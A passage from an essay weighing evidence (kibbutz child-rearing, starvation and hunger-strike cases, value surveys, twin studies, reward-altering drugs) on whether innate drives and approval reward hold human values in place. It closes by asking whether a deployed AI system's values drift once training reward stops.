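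It's also unclear how many individuals changed their minds. *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* reports on 40 kibbutz fathers, of whom 7 preferred communal sleeping, all of them over 50. This looks like one generation replacing another, with some older men keeping a conviction that had conflicted with attachment for decades, though they may also no longer have had small children. But most parents who had opposed home sleeping were satisfied with it once they had it. The update formula would predict this, but people also come to accept arrangements they can't reverse.

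Kibbutz members did not return to the ordinary family life of their grandparents, either. In the early 1990s infants still went to the infants' house from their third or fourth month, for about nine hours a day, six days a week. Attachment probably helps explain why parents had their children sleep at home again, though they seem to have found the daytime separation tolerable.

### Hunger among conscientious objectors

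In 1944 Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, began a starvation experiment with 36 young men. They were conscientious objectors to the Second World War who volunteered so that relief workers would know how to feed Europe's starving. According to *Requirements for essential micronutrients during caloric restriction and fasting*, the men ate about 3,200 kilocalories a day for 12 weeks, then about 1,800 a day for 24 weeks while walking 5 km a day. They lost a quarter of their weight on average. During refeeding, they ate restricted rations at first and then as much as they wanted.

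Most of the men became preoccupied with food, and some took to reading cookbooks. Their interest in sex faded. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute* describes how they neglected their appearance, struggled to make decisions, and grew reluctant to plan or take part in social activities. Their scores for depression and hypochondria on a standard personality questionnaire rose sharply. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* reports that the men, who were pacifists, also had violent and angry impulses and went on impulsive spending sprees. With refeeding, the questionnaire scores returned to normal and the syndrome disappeared.

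The men's convictions, however, seem to have lasted. For *They Starved So That Others Be Better Fed* (2005), Kalm and Semba interviewed 18 of the 36 men about six decades later. All 18 spoke of strong convictions about non-violence and said they would volunteer again, knowing how much they would suffer. Many of the participants had gone on to relief work in Europe, the ministry or other peace work.

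Hunger gives people no particular reason to give up pacifism, so the fact that the men remained pacifists proves little. Their belief that feeding strangers was worth starving for is more relevant, because every meal for 24 weeks gave them a reason to abandon it. In the earlier worked example, belief in the goodness of hardship collapsed on the twelfth cold night, while these men went hungry for 168 days. A few broke the diet, but most kept to it. Perhaps the thought of the people they were helping gave them enough approval reward to outweigh the hunger, or perhaps a conviction like theirs doesn't behave like a value estimate at all. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

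Keys's experiment has other weaknesses as evidence about values. The men were unusually committed to begin with, there was no comparison group who ate normally throughout, and interviews after 60 years rely on survivors and their memories. The hunger was also mild by wartime standards. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* points out that some prisoners in Nazi camps lived on 400 to 800 kilocalories a day or less. Social norms do break down in severe famines, but people in a famine are also watching their relatives die and competing for the remaining food, so hunger is only part of the explanation.

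The experiment still shows that hunger dominated what the men thought about, enjoyed and felt like doing, and that this ended when they ate. In this they resembled the rats that wanted salt for as long as their brains registered a shortage. If someone had asked the men in the twentieth week what they cared about most, they might well have said food, but that would not have meant they had stopped being pacifists.

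### Values in surveys

If drives that everyone shares limit what people can value, values should look broadly similar everywhere, and to some extent they do. In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1992) asked people in 20 countries to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. When he mapped the answers so that values people tended to rate alike were close together, the values formed a rough circle of ten types. Benevolence sits next to universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and across from power and achievement, while stimulation and self-direction sit across from security, conformity and tradition. Researchers have since found similar circles in dozens of other countries.

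The ranking of values, like their structure, is similar across most countries. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, report that people in most countries rank benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top, pleasure around the middle, and power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom.

This ranking is hard to explain if values come directly from innate drives. Pleasure should presumably rank higher, and so should power if the brainstem rewards status, as Byrnes suggests. The mismatch may arise because people want status much more than they approve of wanting it, or because they give the answers that sound best. Schwartz traces his ten types of values to three sources: the needs of individuals as organisms, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival needs of groups. Only the first is a matter of innate drives in any simple sense. A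 society that taught its children to prize power over kindness would have trouble functioning, whatever its members' brainstems rewarded, so societies could share this ranking because they face the same problems of living together.

A questionnaire is also poorly suited to finding the limits of human values, because it covers only the values its designer thought to include. Schwartz had no reason to ask people whether unrelieved agony was one of their guiding principles.

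Other researchers follow the same people over time. Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019) review such studies in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* and find that adults' values are fairly stable over periods of years, though they can change. Much of the evidence consists of correlations between people's earlier and later scores, and a high correlation shows only that people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a country rated tradition two points lower than they had ten years before, the correlation would be 1 even though the country had come to value tradition much less.

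Adults also tend to keep the same friends, language and line of work, any of which could keep their values stable without a drive. To detect whether a drive pulls values back, researchers need to observe them after something has shifted them. *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo, 2013) describes a study that came close to this, which followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. Some of the migrants' values shifted soon after the move, then moved back towards their starting point over the next two years.

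This pattern is consistent with a pull on the migrants' values, but the cause is unclear. Their answers in the first months may have reflected excitement or worry about being in a new country, which then wore off. Old habits and old friends could also have drawn them back.

### Twins and heritability

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason. In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If identical twins' scores for tradition correlated at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, heritability would be 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 40 per cent.

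*Beyond Culture and the Family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews estimates from twin studies. Genes account for a meaningful share of the differences in people's values, and much of the rest comes from experiences that twins don't share. Growing up in the same family does little to make people's values alike. These estimates rely on the assumption that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. Ebenstein and colleagues doubt this, because parents, teachers and friends may treat identical twins more alike, and each identical twin spends much of childhood with someone very similar. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates overstate the influence of genes.

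Even a perfect estimate wouldn't reveal whether a shared drive limits values. Suppose that the strength of some value in person *i* is

Vᵢ = S + Gᵢ + Eᵢ

where S is the effect of drives that everyone has in equal measure, Gᵢ is the effect of that person's particular genes, and Eᵢ is the effect of her particular experience. Heritability is the variance of G divided by the variance of V. Since S is the same for everyone, it adds nothing to either variance and drops out. If the horror of agony were equally strong in every human being, it could rule out whole ways of life, and its heritability would be zero.

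High heritability doesn't mean that a population's values can't drift. Height is highly heritable, yet in many countries people grew several centimetres taller on average during the twentieth century as food and health improved. A value could likewise be 80 per cent heritable while an entire population drifted away from it, as long as people kept the same rank relative to one another. A heritability estimate also applies only to the range of upbringings in the sample. Kibbutz child-rearing shows that an unusual upbringing can weaken the influence of parents' background, at least on schooling. Ebenstein and colleagues found that each extra year of parental education raised the chance of qualifying for higher education by about 1.5 percentage points for children raised at home, but by about 1 point for those who grew up entirely in the children's house.

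Evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues from heritability that genes contribute more to human values than shard theory allows. Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, holds that values are learned habits of choice that grow out of crude, genetically specified reward circuits. Miller objects that every psychological trait with reliably measurable differences between people has turned out to be heritable, and that behavioural traits tend to become more heritable as people grow up. On shard theory as he reads it, genes do most of their shaping before birth, so their influence should fade as experience accumulates. He also cites brain studies that find heritable differences in every region, including the cortex, which shard theorists believe starts out more or less random.

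Byrnes accepts the twin data and thinks lifelong learning from partly heritable rewards would produce them. He thinks heritability rises with age because people need time to find what suits them. He imagines a woman whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but whose sheltered childhood never exposes her to them. She can't be an authoritarian as a child, but by adulthood she will probably have met the arguments and found them appealing. Byrnes also agrees that genes lay down the cortex's large-scale wiring. He thinks this makes certain patterns easier to learn, but people still have to learn them.

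Byrnes is right that learned values can be heritable, so Miller's evidence doesn't refute him. It doesn't support him much either, since innate content in the cortex remains a rival explanation, and Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function would incline anyone towards authoritarianism. Genes can also influence what people learn without changing their drives. A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* gives the example of someone who is genetically small and weak. Aggressive people are more dangerous to him, so he learns to be more fearful than a large man with the same innate rewards.

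### Drugs that act on reward

A more direct test would be to alter the reward circuits of adults and see whether their values change. Doctors unintentionally do something like this when they treat Parkinson's disease. Some neurons release dopamine in a pattern that resembles the prediction error, r − V, in the update formula. Parkinson's kills many of the brain's dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

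Weintraub and colleagues (2010) measured how often this happens in the DOMINION study, a survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Among patients on agonists, 17.1 per cent had a disorder involving at least one of the four behaviours, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Across the whole sample, 5.0 per cent had a gambling problem and 5.7 per cent bought compulsively. Doctors hadn't assigned the drugs at random, so patients on agonists may have differed in other ways, and the problems were more common among younger and unmarried patients. But the association remained after adjustment for such differences, and the behaviour often fades when doctors reduce the dose. One proposed mechanism is that constant stimulation of the receptors hides the dips in dopamine that normally follow a loss. In the formula, V then rises after wins and hardly falls after losses.

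DOMINION surveyed what patients did, and patients can do things they disapprove of. Many hide their gambling from their families and are ashamed of it. A man who hides his losses from his wife still seems to think he shouldn't gamble away their savings. If so, the drug changed his urges but not that value, at least for a while. Other patients may come to defend their gambling, and a survey of behaviour wouldn't distinguish them from those who disapprove of it.

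GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and suppress appetite, work in the opposite direction. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with the disorder either semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but they did not drink less often. The trial was small and short, and nausea, a common side effect, could also have made people drink less.

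People who take these drugs to lose weight have often wanted to eat less for years, but their appetite kept them from doing so. When the drugs weaken their appetite, they act more in line with a considered value they already held. For them, weakening a drive makes that value more secure, which is the opposite of what a simple anchor theory would suggest.

Nine weeks may be too short to show whether values eventually change too. Researchers could give Schwartz's questionnaire, with added questions about food and company, to people before they start a GLP-1 drug and again several years later, and compare them with similar people who never take one. If learned values depend on continual innate reward, people whose appetite has been low for years should come to care less about cooking or long dinners with friends, even when they think about it calmly. If they still care as much, those values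 probably don't depend on the drive.

### Which sense of "anchor" fits

The kibbutz is the best evidence that drives pull values back, though more for a community than for a person. Its members' practices moved far from what attachment favours, then returned part of the way over several decades, helped by cheap loans, foreign psychology and a new generation. Within one parent's lifetime, a pull that weak would be hard to distinguish from drift that was only slowing down. In the Minnesota experiment, hunger pulled on the men's interests much more quickly, and the pull ended when the hunger did. There was no sign of a similar pull on the convictions that had brought them there.

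Twin studies are also compatible with a pull on values, but towards a different point for each person. Such a pull would maintain differences between individuals without holding humanity's values as a whole in any particular place. Stable survey scores fit slowing at least as well as they fit a pull, since people's circumstances change slowly and their values may change at the same pace.

The drug evidence shows that reward circuits strongly influence urges. It does not support a claim about values, in any of the three senses, until someone measures what patients approve of as well as what they do.

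Drives may also limit which values anyone can hold. Such limits could explain why the same circular arrangement and ranking of values recur in Schwartz's surveys, but so could the demands of living in groups. Limits are still plausible in extreme cases, because it would be very surprising to find a people who prized agony for its own sake. But a limit that ruled out only prizing agony would allow nearly every value people have fought over.

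## Why do human values still change so much?

In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world. In 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. People still got hungry, felt pain and loved their children much as they had in 1750, and a cause that stays the same can't explain a change by itself. So either innate drives had little bearing on slavery, or something overcame them, or some drives let values change a lot while the drives themselves stay the same.

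### When drives leave the choice open

Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, argued in 2023 that human values are mainly concepts that people learn from language and culture and that connect only loosely to innate drives. On his account, a child's brain learns to predict what it sees and hears, including what people say. People often talk about honesty and loyalty, and both ideas help a child predict whom others will blame, so she may understand them before she cares about either. She comes to care about them through reward. When her parents praise her for telling the truth and call it "good", a word she already associates with pleasant things, her brain's reward system attaches some of that value to honesty itself.

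In Millidge's account, drives matter most when people are short of something. Hunger and danger bring strong rewards and punishments, which largely determine what people do. But most adults in rich countries are fed, warm and safe nearly all day, so they rarely experience these rewards and punishments. They still have to decide how to live, and Millidge thinks they fall back on asking what they *should* do, which their culture has already taught them.

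Suppose the student is choosing between law and medicine. Either career would keep her fed, warm and safe, so we can score both at +10. If she grew up hearing that doctors are noble, that might add half a point to medicine, which would be enough for her to choose it. But if medicine would leave her hungry, and so scored −10, she would choose law despite the extra half point.

Millidge describes two ways in which a concept such as duty can guide a doctor. She can picture what a good doctor would do and then do it, without any innate reward. Or her cortex can influence the reward system directly. The cortex seems to do this when someone looks at a photograph of a snake without fear, by overriding a cruder alarm response. Millidge suggests that the same connections allow the thought of duty to produce its own reward, which then trains the doctor's habits.

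If Millidge is right, values can also change without any new experience of hunger, cold or comfort. Say the student values free speech at +5 and has hardly thought about farm subsidies. Everyone she hears defending free speech also defends the subsidies, so her brain comes to represent the two as similar. If value carries over in proportion to similarity, and the similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.6, her value for the subsidies rises from +0.5 to +3. He thinks this is why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions are correlated, and why repetition alone works as propaganda. The update formula can't explain this kind of change, because no reward has arrived to correct her values.

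Millidge calls his account speculative and probably wrong in many details. One critic raised a more basic objection, that evolution had to equip people to reproduce as well as to eat, so it probably gave them drives such as status-seeking that persist even when they are well fed. The critic added that drives influence what people learn about. Another commenter gave the example of babies, who stare at faces long before they have any practical use for recognising them.

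Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, but argued that people get it by living up to whatever the people around them value, so the same drive leads to piety in one place and skateboarding in another. He thought staring at faces mainly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway.

The answer preserves his conclusion but somewhat weakens the argument for it. If people are competing for status all day, innate reward isn't rare in rich countries, and people consult their culture because one of their drives rewards them for it, not because their drives are inactive.

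In a reply to a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that language models absorb culture by predicting text, whereas people absorb it because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they look up to. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he points out that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, or go out of their way to annoy them. That counts against prediction as the main way people absorb culture, because a thirteen-year-old can predict what her father will think of her clothes without coming to agree with him.

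Millidge also expects cultural roles to start collapsing once they endanger basic necessities. This often happens, but there are some striking exceptions.

### Hunger and argument

On 1 March 1981 Bobby Sands, an IRA member in the Maze prison near Belfast, stopped eating. He and other republican prisoners wanted the British government to stop treating them as ordinary criminals. Their demands included the right to wear their own clothes and to refuse prison work. More men joined the strike at intervals. Ten men died after 46 to 73 days without food, although they could have eaten at any time.

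Sands died on the sixty-sixth day of his hunger strike. In the worked example, a belief in hardship that started at +5 turned negative on the twelfth night. To stay positive for 66 nights, such a belief would have to start above +2,000. Either the hunger strikers' convictions were several hundred times as strong as the student's, or something was continually renewing them, or such convictions don't follow the formula at all.

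The hunger strike disproves any claim that hunger limits what people will do for a cause. But the strikers may not have felt hunger at full strength. People who stop eating altogether often report that their appetite fades after the first few days, whereas the Minnesota volunteers, who ate a little every day, thought about food for months. The strikers still had nausea and failing eyesight, and they knew they were dying, any of which would make most people reconsider.

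It is also hard to credit argument with the strikers' persistence. They had reasons they could state and defend, but they also had comrades relying on them, and about 30,000 people voted to make Sands a member of Parliament while he was starving. A man in that position might hold out because he was convinced, because he couldn't bear to let the others down, or because he knew how people would remember him, and he probably couldn't have separated these motives himself.

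The philosopher Peter Singer made the general case for reason that year in *The Expanding Circle*, which is partly a reply to Wilson. Singer accepts that human altruism began with care for relatives and for people likely to return a favour. But people who live together also have to justify their conduct in terms that others can accept from their own position, and "I should have more because I am me" convinces nobody else. Once someone grants that her own interests count for no more than her neighbour's, she will struggle to explain why her neighbour's should count for more than a stranger's. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people step on without knowing how far it will take them. He thinks it leads to equal consideration for every creature that can suffer, which goes far beyond anything natural selection favoured.

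Singer also uses Wilson's biology to argue against him. Suppose someone finds it self-evident that her own people matter more than foreigners. If she learns that she feels this way because the feeling helped her ancestors spread their genes, she has less reason to trust it. On this view, learning that a feeling is innate is often the first step towards overruling it.

But an argument can't move people who don't mind being inconsistent. Singer answers that most people do mind, because conflict between their principles and their conduct makes them uncomfortable. Wilson could reply that this discomfort is another innate motivator, as he said people would find whenever they tried to judge their drives from outside.

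I think Singer can afford to concede this.

 

Curiosity may well be innate, and without it there might be no mathematicians, but it doesn't determine which theorems they prove. Similarly, a dislike of inconsistency could keep people reasoning, while the reasons they consider determine what they conclude.

The history of slavery still complicates his view. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, attacked slaveholding in the fourth century, arguing in part that nobody could name a fair price for a being made in the image of God. The argument was available for some 1,400 years before any large movement acted on it. So a good argument may have been necessary for abolition, but something else has to explain why abolition succeeded when it did.

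### Slaves, strangers and leaves

Millidge and Byrnes argued about this history in 2025, in the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Millidge cited slavery against Byrnes, writing that almost nobody had minded it, though this overlooks the enslaved people themselves. He made the same point about meat, which most people today enjoy without thinking much about the animals. If compassion is innate and responds to suffering, it has evidently failed to respond to a great deal of suffering close by.

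Millidge adds that some moral rules spread because cooperation benefits even selfish people. He attributes universal compassion to culture and reasoning, and considers it deeply unnatural to human instinct.

Byrnes replied that Millidge was overstating the gap between universal compassion and human instinct. He argued that every movement or ideology draws on at least one innately motivating feeling, such as compassion, spite, righteous indignation, curiosity or the enjoyment of power. Campaigners for distant strangers draw mostly on compassion, while xenophobes draw on something equally innate. Where people end up is complicated and may not be fully determined by these feelings, but he thinks it is no coincidence that nobody campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves.

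He also denied that indifference to slaves was a puzzle for him. A system that learns from reward will be indifferent to anything its reward function doesn't include, as he is to the leaves. Compassion does need explaining, and he had brought it up to show that it can exist, without claiming that it is common.

This is a reasonable defence, but it makes his position very hard to test. The list of innate feelings is long and some of them conflict, so almost any movement will match at least one. The list can explain the abolitionists by their compassion and the slaveholders by their enjoyment of power, but it could have explained them equally well if each had behaved like the other.

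People have also cared about things almost as arbitrary as counting leaves. In the 1650s Patriarch Nikon of Moscow ordered Russian Christians to cross themselves with three fingers instead of two. Many of those who refused, known as Old Believers, accepted exile or death, and thousands eventually burned themselves alive. Byrnes could say that they cared about God, their ancestors and one another's respect, and that the fingers only stood for these things. He would almost certainly be right, but he could say the same about a sect that counted leaves, and *Social drives 2* accepts that competition for approval can leave people "caring deeply about who-knows-what-random-thing". If his theory fits a world with leaf-counters as well as it fits a world without them, the absence of leaf-counters is no evidence for it.

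To make the claim testable, Byrnes would have to list the feelings in advance and say what each can and can't make people care about. Researchers could then invent some causes, half about suffering that few people had heard of and half about something arbitrary, such as leaves. Volunteers would join groups whose members praised commitment to one cause or the other, and after some months the praise would stop. If only commitment to the causes about suffering lasted, that would suggest that compassion had helped sustain it independently of praise. If commitment to both kinds lasted equally well, or both kinds were abandoned, praise would seem to explain most of the commitment, and the choice of cause very little.

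Such an experiment couldn't show that people acquire values with no innate motive behind them, because praise is presumably rewarding too. If we read Byrnes's claim that strictly, it is compatible with any history of human values.

### When the reward depends on other people's opinions

Praise may be the most important case. Byrnes proposed his theory of approval reward to explain how one innate drive could make people value such different things. The reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A man dealing with a friend feels good if she seems pleased with him and bad if she seems displeased. The effect is larger if he likes her and if she seems important to him. Byrnes thinks it can reverse with an enemy, so that annoying the enemy becomes enjoyable.

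Byrnes holds that a thought can set off approval reward, as it can other innate reactions, so the friend doesn't have to be there. People can get a faint version of the reward by imagining how they would look to those they admire. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important to him compliments one of his posts, for example, he gets a strong urge to reread it. He eventually concluded that he was imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it.

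The theory also links reward to what people endorse, which most of the evidence about drives does not. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and think reading is embarrassing, he will regard the walks as what he really wants and the books as an addiction. If his friends are studious, he will blame his restlessness for taking him away from his books. He enjoys both activities just as much in either case. Byrnes argues that people tend to picture themselves from the outside when they think about themselves, so approval reward strongly influences which desires they accept as their own.

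In the hardship example, suppose the student's friends are ascetics whose praise, real or imagined, is worth +3 a night. The cold is still worth −2, so each night now brings +1. Her value for hardship falls from +5 to about 2.4 after ten nights and 1.5 after twenty, then settles at +1. Because it never turns negative, she can go on believing in hardship as long as the praise continues.

Then her friends lose interest in asceticism. The praise stops, each night is worth −2 again, and her value for hardship turns negative on the fourth night. If they also laugh at her, and the laughter is worth −1, her value turns negative on the third night. She still dislikes cold and enjoys praise as much as before. Her innate drives still pull on her values, but towards −2 or −3 instead of +1, because her friends changed their minds.

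### Why people may welcome a change in their own values

Most people are relieved to have left some of their earlier values behind, and many hope to become wiser than they are now. This is odd if they want to achieve their present goals. Someone who wants to cure cancer, for example, should want to keep that goal until there is a cure. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes expects any agent that plans ahead and has no approval reward to preserve its goals this way by default.

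He argues instead that people mostly want to have the desires that would impress their friends and the people they look up to, if those people could read their minds. A person's friends can't read her mind, but her own reward system responds to her thoughts, which has much the same effect. This process doesn't inherently favour her current values. If her friends admire people who grow and change, she will feel good about changing.

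The same change of mind can look like growth or weakness, as in Byrnes's joke, "I'm open-minded, you're persuadable, he's a flip-flopper." How it looks depends heavily on whether onlookers approve of the change.

Approval can also hold values in place. Some groups admire constancy, as the families and comrades of the hunger strikers did, and a member who wavers will feel ashamed. Byrnes adds that people want to impress real people in the future as well as imaginary ones now, so they have a reason to keep desires that will help them do that. He also says that approval affects whom a person admires, and therefore what she finds admirable, so a set of values can become mildly self-sustaining.

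A commenter on the essay claims to have used this loop deliberately, by replacing the imaginary person whose approval mattered with a fictional character who approved of self-interest. The commenter reports soon feeling proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and being hardly affected since then by the deaths of loved ones. If this anonymous account is accurate, a person can change their values considerably by changing their imaginary audience, though one account doesn't show that people in general can.

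### How good is the evidence?

Approval reward is a hypothesis, which Byrnes attributes to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, researchers have not yet identified the cell groups he thinks tell friends from enemies. He supports the idea mostly by pointing to the many familiar things it would explain, including pride, blame-avoidance and the flatterers who surround powerful people. Because it can explain so much so easily, it needs to be supported by a different kind of evidence.

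People with weak approval reward could provide some evidence about the theory. Byrnes suggests that many sociopaths have weak approval reward, because their bodies react unusually weakly to other people. If so, their values should change less than most people's when their friends' values change, as long as they have nothing else at stake. They should also take less pride in having outgrown their old opinions. Both predictions could turn out to be false.

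In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues against the common view that people genetically inherit mental equipment specialised for social rules, and proposes that much of this psychology is a product of cultural evolution. Byrnes's account doesn't require an instinct for rules, since a general liking for approval would lead people to follow them. But if culture can build the motive to follow rules as well as the rules themselves, there is another possible explanation besides approval reward, and the strength of the motive could vary between societies much more than hunger does.

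There is better evidence that people everywhere want status. Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed it in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). They define status, as distinct from power or money, as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. To count as fundamental, the desire had to affect well-being, direct a wide range of behaviour, exist across cultures and not be just a by-product of another desire.

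Anderson and his colleagues concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. People with more status tend to have higher self-esteem and better mental and physical health. People watch closely for changes in their standing, react strongly to threats to it, and prefer groups in which they rank higher. The need to belong doesn't seem to account for all this, since someone can be fully accepted by a group and still mind being at the bottom of it. The pattern holds across sexes, ages, personalities and cultures.

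Some of this evidence is correlational, and being healthy and confident may also help people win respect. The desire for respect could also be universal without being innate, since people everywhere could learn to want respect if it helps them get food, mates and allies. Still, an innate drive is the simpler explanation for a desire this widespread. The difference matters little here, because in either case people want respect and their neighbours decide what earns it.

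Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, finds this alarming. In *Morality is Scary* (2021) he argues that people's moral ideals come largely from competition for status. People compete over some feature of human values, often an accident of history, and the competition exaggerates it. One of his examples is devotion to parents in China, which became more and more demanding. Eventually people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent, and this would have felt like moral progress to those involved.

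Dai has also suggested that the subject gets so little attention because people lose status by admitting that they hold a moral view to gain status. The same reluctance to admit wanting status may be one reason Schwartz's respondents ranked power so low.

He may be too pessimistic, because competition for status can also reward honesty or generosity. Abolitionists presumably enjoyed one another's respect. If competition for status helped abolition spread, it could explain why an argument that had failed for centuries succeeded within a few generations, once admired people began to make it. But the same process could have spread a worse idea just as fast.

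### How a whole group can drift

A variation on the earlier toy model shows how this kind of drive affects a population. Suppose 100 people each take random steps along the line, and approval pulls each of them towards the group's average. Nobody strays far from the others, but the pull doesn't hold the average in place. Most of the individual steps cancel out, so the average moves only about a tenth of a step per round. After 10,000 rounds, it is typically about 10 steps from where it began, and the group has moved with it.

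Now suppose they all admire the same person, who ignores them. Her steps don't cancel against anyone else's, so after 10,000 rounds she is typically about 100 steps from where she started, with her admirers close behind. Approval then keeps the group together but doesn't slow its drift.

Even a weak pull towards a fixed point limits how far she drifts in the long run. If some other influence undoes just a hundredth of her displacement each time, she typically stays within about 7 steps of that point however long the model runs, and so do her admirers. Real groups are messier, since people admire several others at once and join new groups. But the model suggests checking, for any particular value, whether some drive gives it a fixed point that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

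### What satisfies a drive

Hunger limits how far values about food can drift. Cultures disagree about eating pork and crickets, and many people learn to enjoy chilli even though it hurts. But praise can't make sawdust nourishing, so a community that came to admire a sawdust diet would still go hungry every day. The drive to relieve pain sets a similar limit. People can learn to welcome particular pains, as runners do, but an untreated burn hurts regardless of what their culture thinks of it.

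Nothing satisfies the drives for approval and status as reliably as food satisfies hunger. People have to impress someone whose opinion matters, and people have been impressed by scholarship, scalps, modesty, pale skin, suntans and large families. These drives can be as old and as strong as hunger and still let a society's values move almost anywhere, because each generation's rewards depend on what the people around it already admire.

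Attachment lies between the two. An infant needs someone familiar who is physically there and responds to her, and a culture can't substitute a flag or a weekly rota of strangers. But that person can be a mother, a grandmother or a nurse, and the hours they spend apart can vary a good deal. Kibbutz parents who began bringing their children home at night still left them in the infants' house all day. Culture has even more influence over what adults think love requires of them, as the flesh in the broth suggests.

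A drive with a fixed satisfier always pushes in the same direction, but people can still act against it. Every day, hunger pushed the strikers in the Maze to eat, but ten of them refused food until they died. The attachment their families felt had more effect on the strike. At the end of July, Paddy Quinn's mother let doctors treat him after 47 days without food, when he could no longer decide for himself. Other families did the same or made it clear that they would, although many of their neighbours revered the men who had died. The prisoners called off the strike on 3 October.

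## Without reward in use, would an AI system's values drift or hold?

The hunger strikers couldn't stop feeling hungry, even though they refused to eat. A language model in ordinary use has no comparable signal, because the rewards that shaped it stopped when its training ended. Whether its values then drift or hold depends on what training left behind and on whether anything keeps changing the system.

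Alex Turner, one of the proposers of shard theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a model trained with reward won't necessarily seek it once the model is in use and the reward has stopped. He compares reward to a chisel because it shapes a network whether or not the network comes to seek it. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as spotting the rubbish and reaching for it. The presses don't strengthen thoughts about the button, because those thoughts didn't contribute to the success. The robot may later work out what the button does and still have no inclination to press it.

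The arithmetic of a common family of training methods supports him. In the simplest version, each action changes the network's weights by

α × r × g

where α and r are again the learning rate and the reward, and g is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more likely. A reward of +2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of +1, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The reward appears only in this training rule. The network itself takes in a view of the room and puts out a movement, and the movement would be the same if someone had unplugged the button. So training leaves dispositions, and a system can go on acting on them without fresh reward.

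Turner allows that a system could care about reward. Training would also have strengthened thoughts about scoring well if they had often come just before high scores. Byrnes mostly considers a different kind of system, in which one algorithm makes plans while another keeps correcting the system's desires against the reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he expects this correction to bring the desires ever closer to what the function rewards. This claim concerns systems that are still learning, so it doesn't conflict with Turner's point about what a system keeps once learning stops.

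### Do systems in use still have fixed weights?

Systems that learn from reward typically stop learning once developers deploy them, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) in *Position*. AlphaGo, for instance, learned nothing during the match in which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Deployed language models also gain nothing from the tasks they meet, according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). In December 2026, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the models companies use still don't learn continuously, although the article profiles a start-up selling a remedy.

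Part of the reason is technical. A neural network stores what it has learned across many shared weights, so training it on something new can overwrite something old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Some AI systems already learn from reward in use. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a system that updates its value estimates from the results of its own matches. Tab, a tool from the programming software company Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor treats programmers' reactions as reward, and Behdin and colleagues report that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes one and a half to two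 hours.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company gathers billions of words and word fragments from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and can release a new version every five hours. This is standing reward in almost the full sense. But the weights stay fixed between releases, and Cursor tests each new version before most users get it, whereas what hunger teaches a person takes effect without review.

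Behdin and colleagues think far more systems should work this way. They argue that the world changes after deployment, partly because of what the system itself does, so a fixed policy gets worse until someone retrains it. They answer the objection that developers can test a fixed system more thoroughly by arguing that an outdated system is also unsafe. They limit their case to systems with a trustworthy measure of success. Lyft can count completed rides, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a chatbot's advice was honest.

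### What happens to a value of +5

Suppose training has left a system with a value estimate of +5 for candour, so it strongly favours telling users things they would rather not hear. With fixed weights, the learning rate α is zero, so V stays at +5 however users react and whether or not candour was worth teaching.

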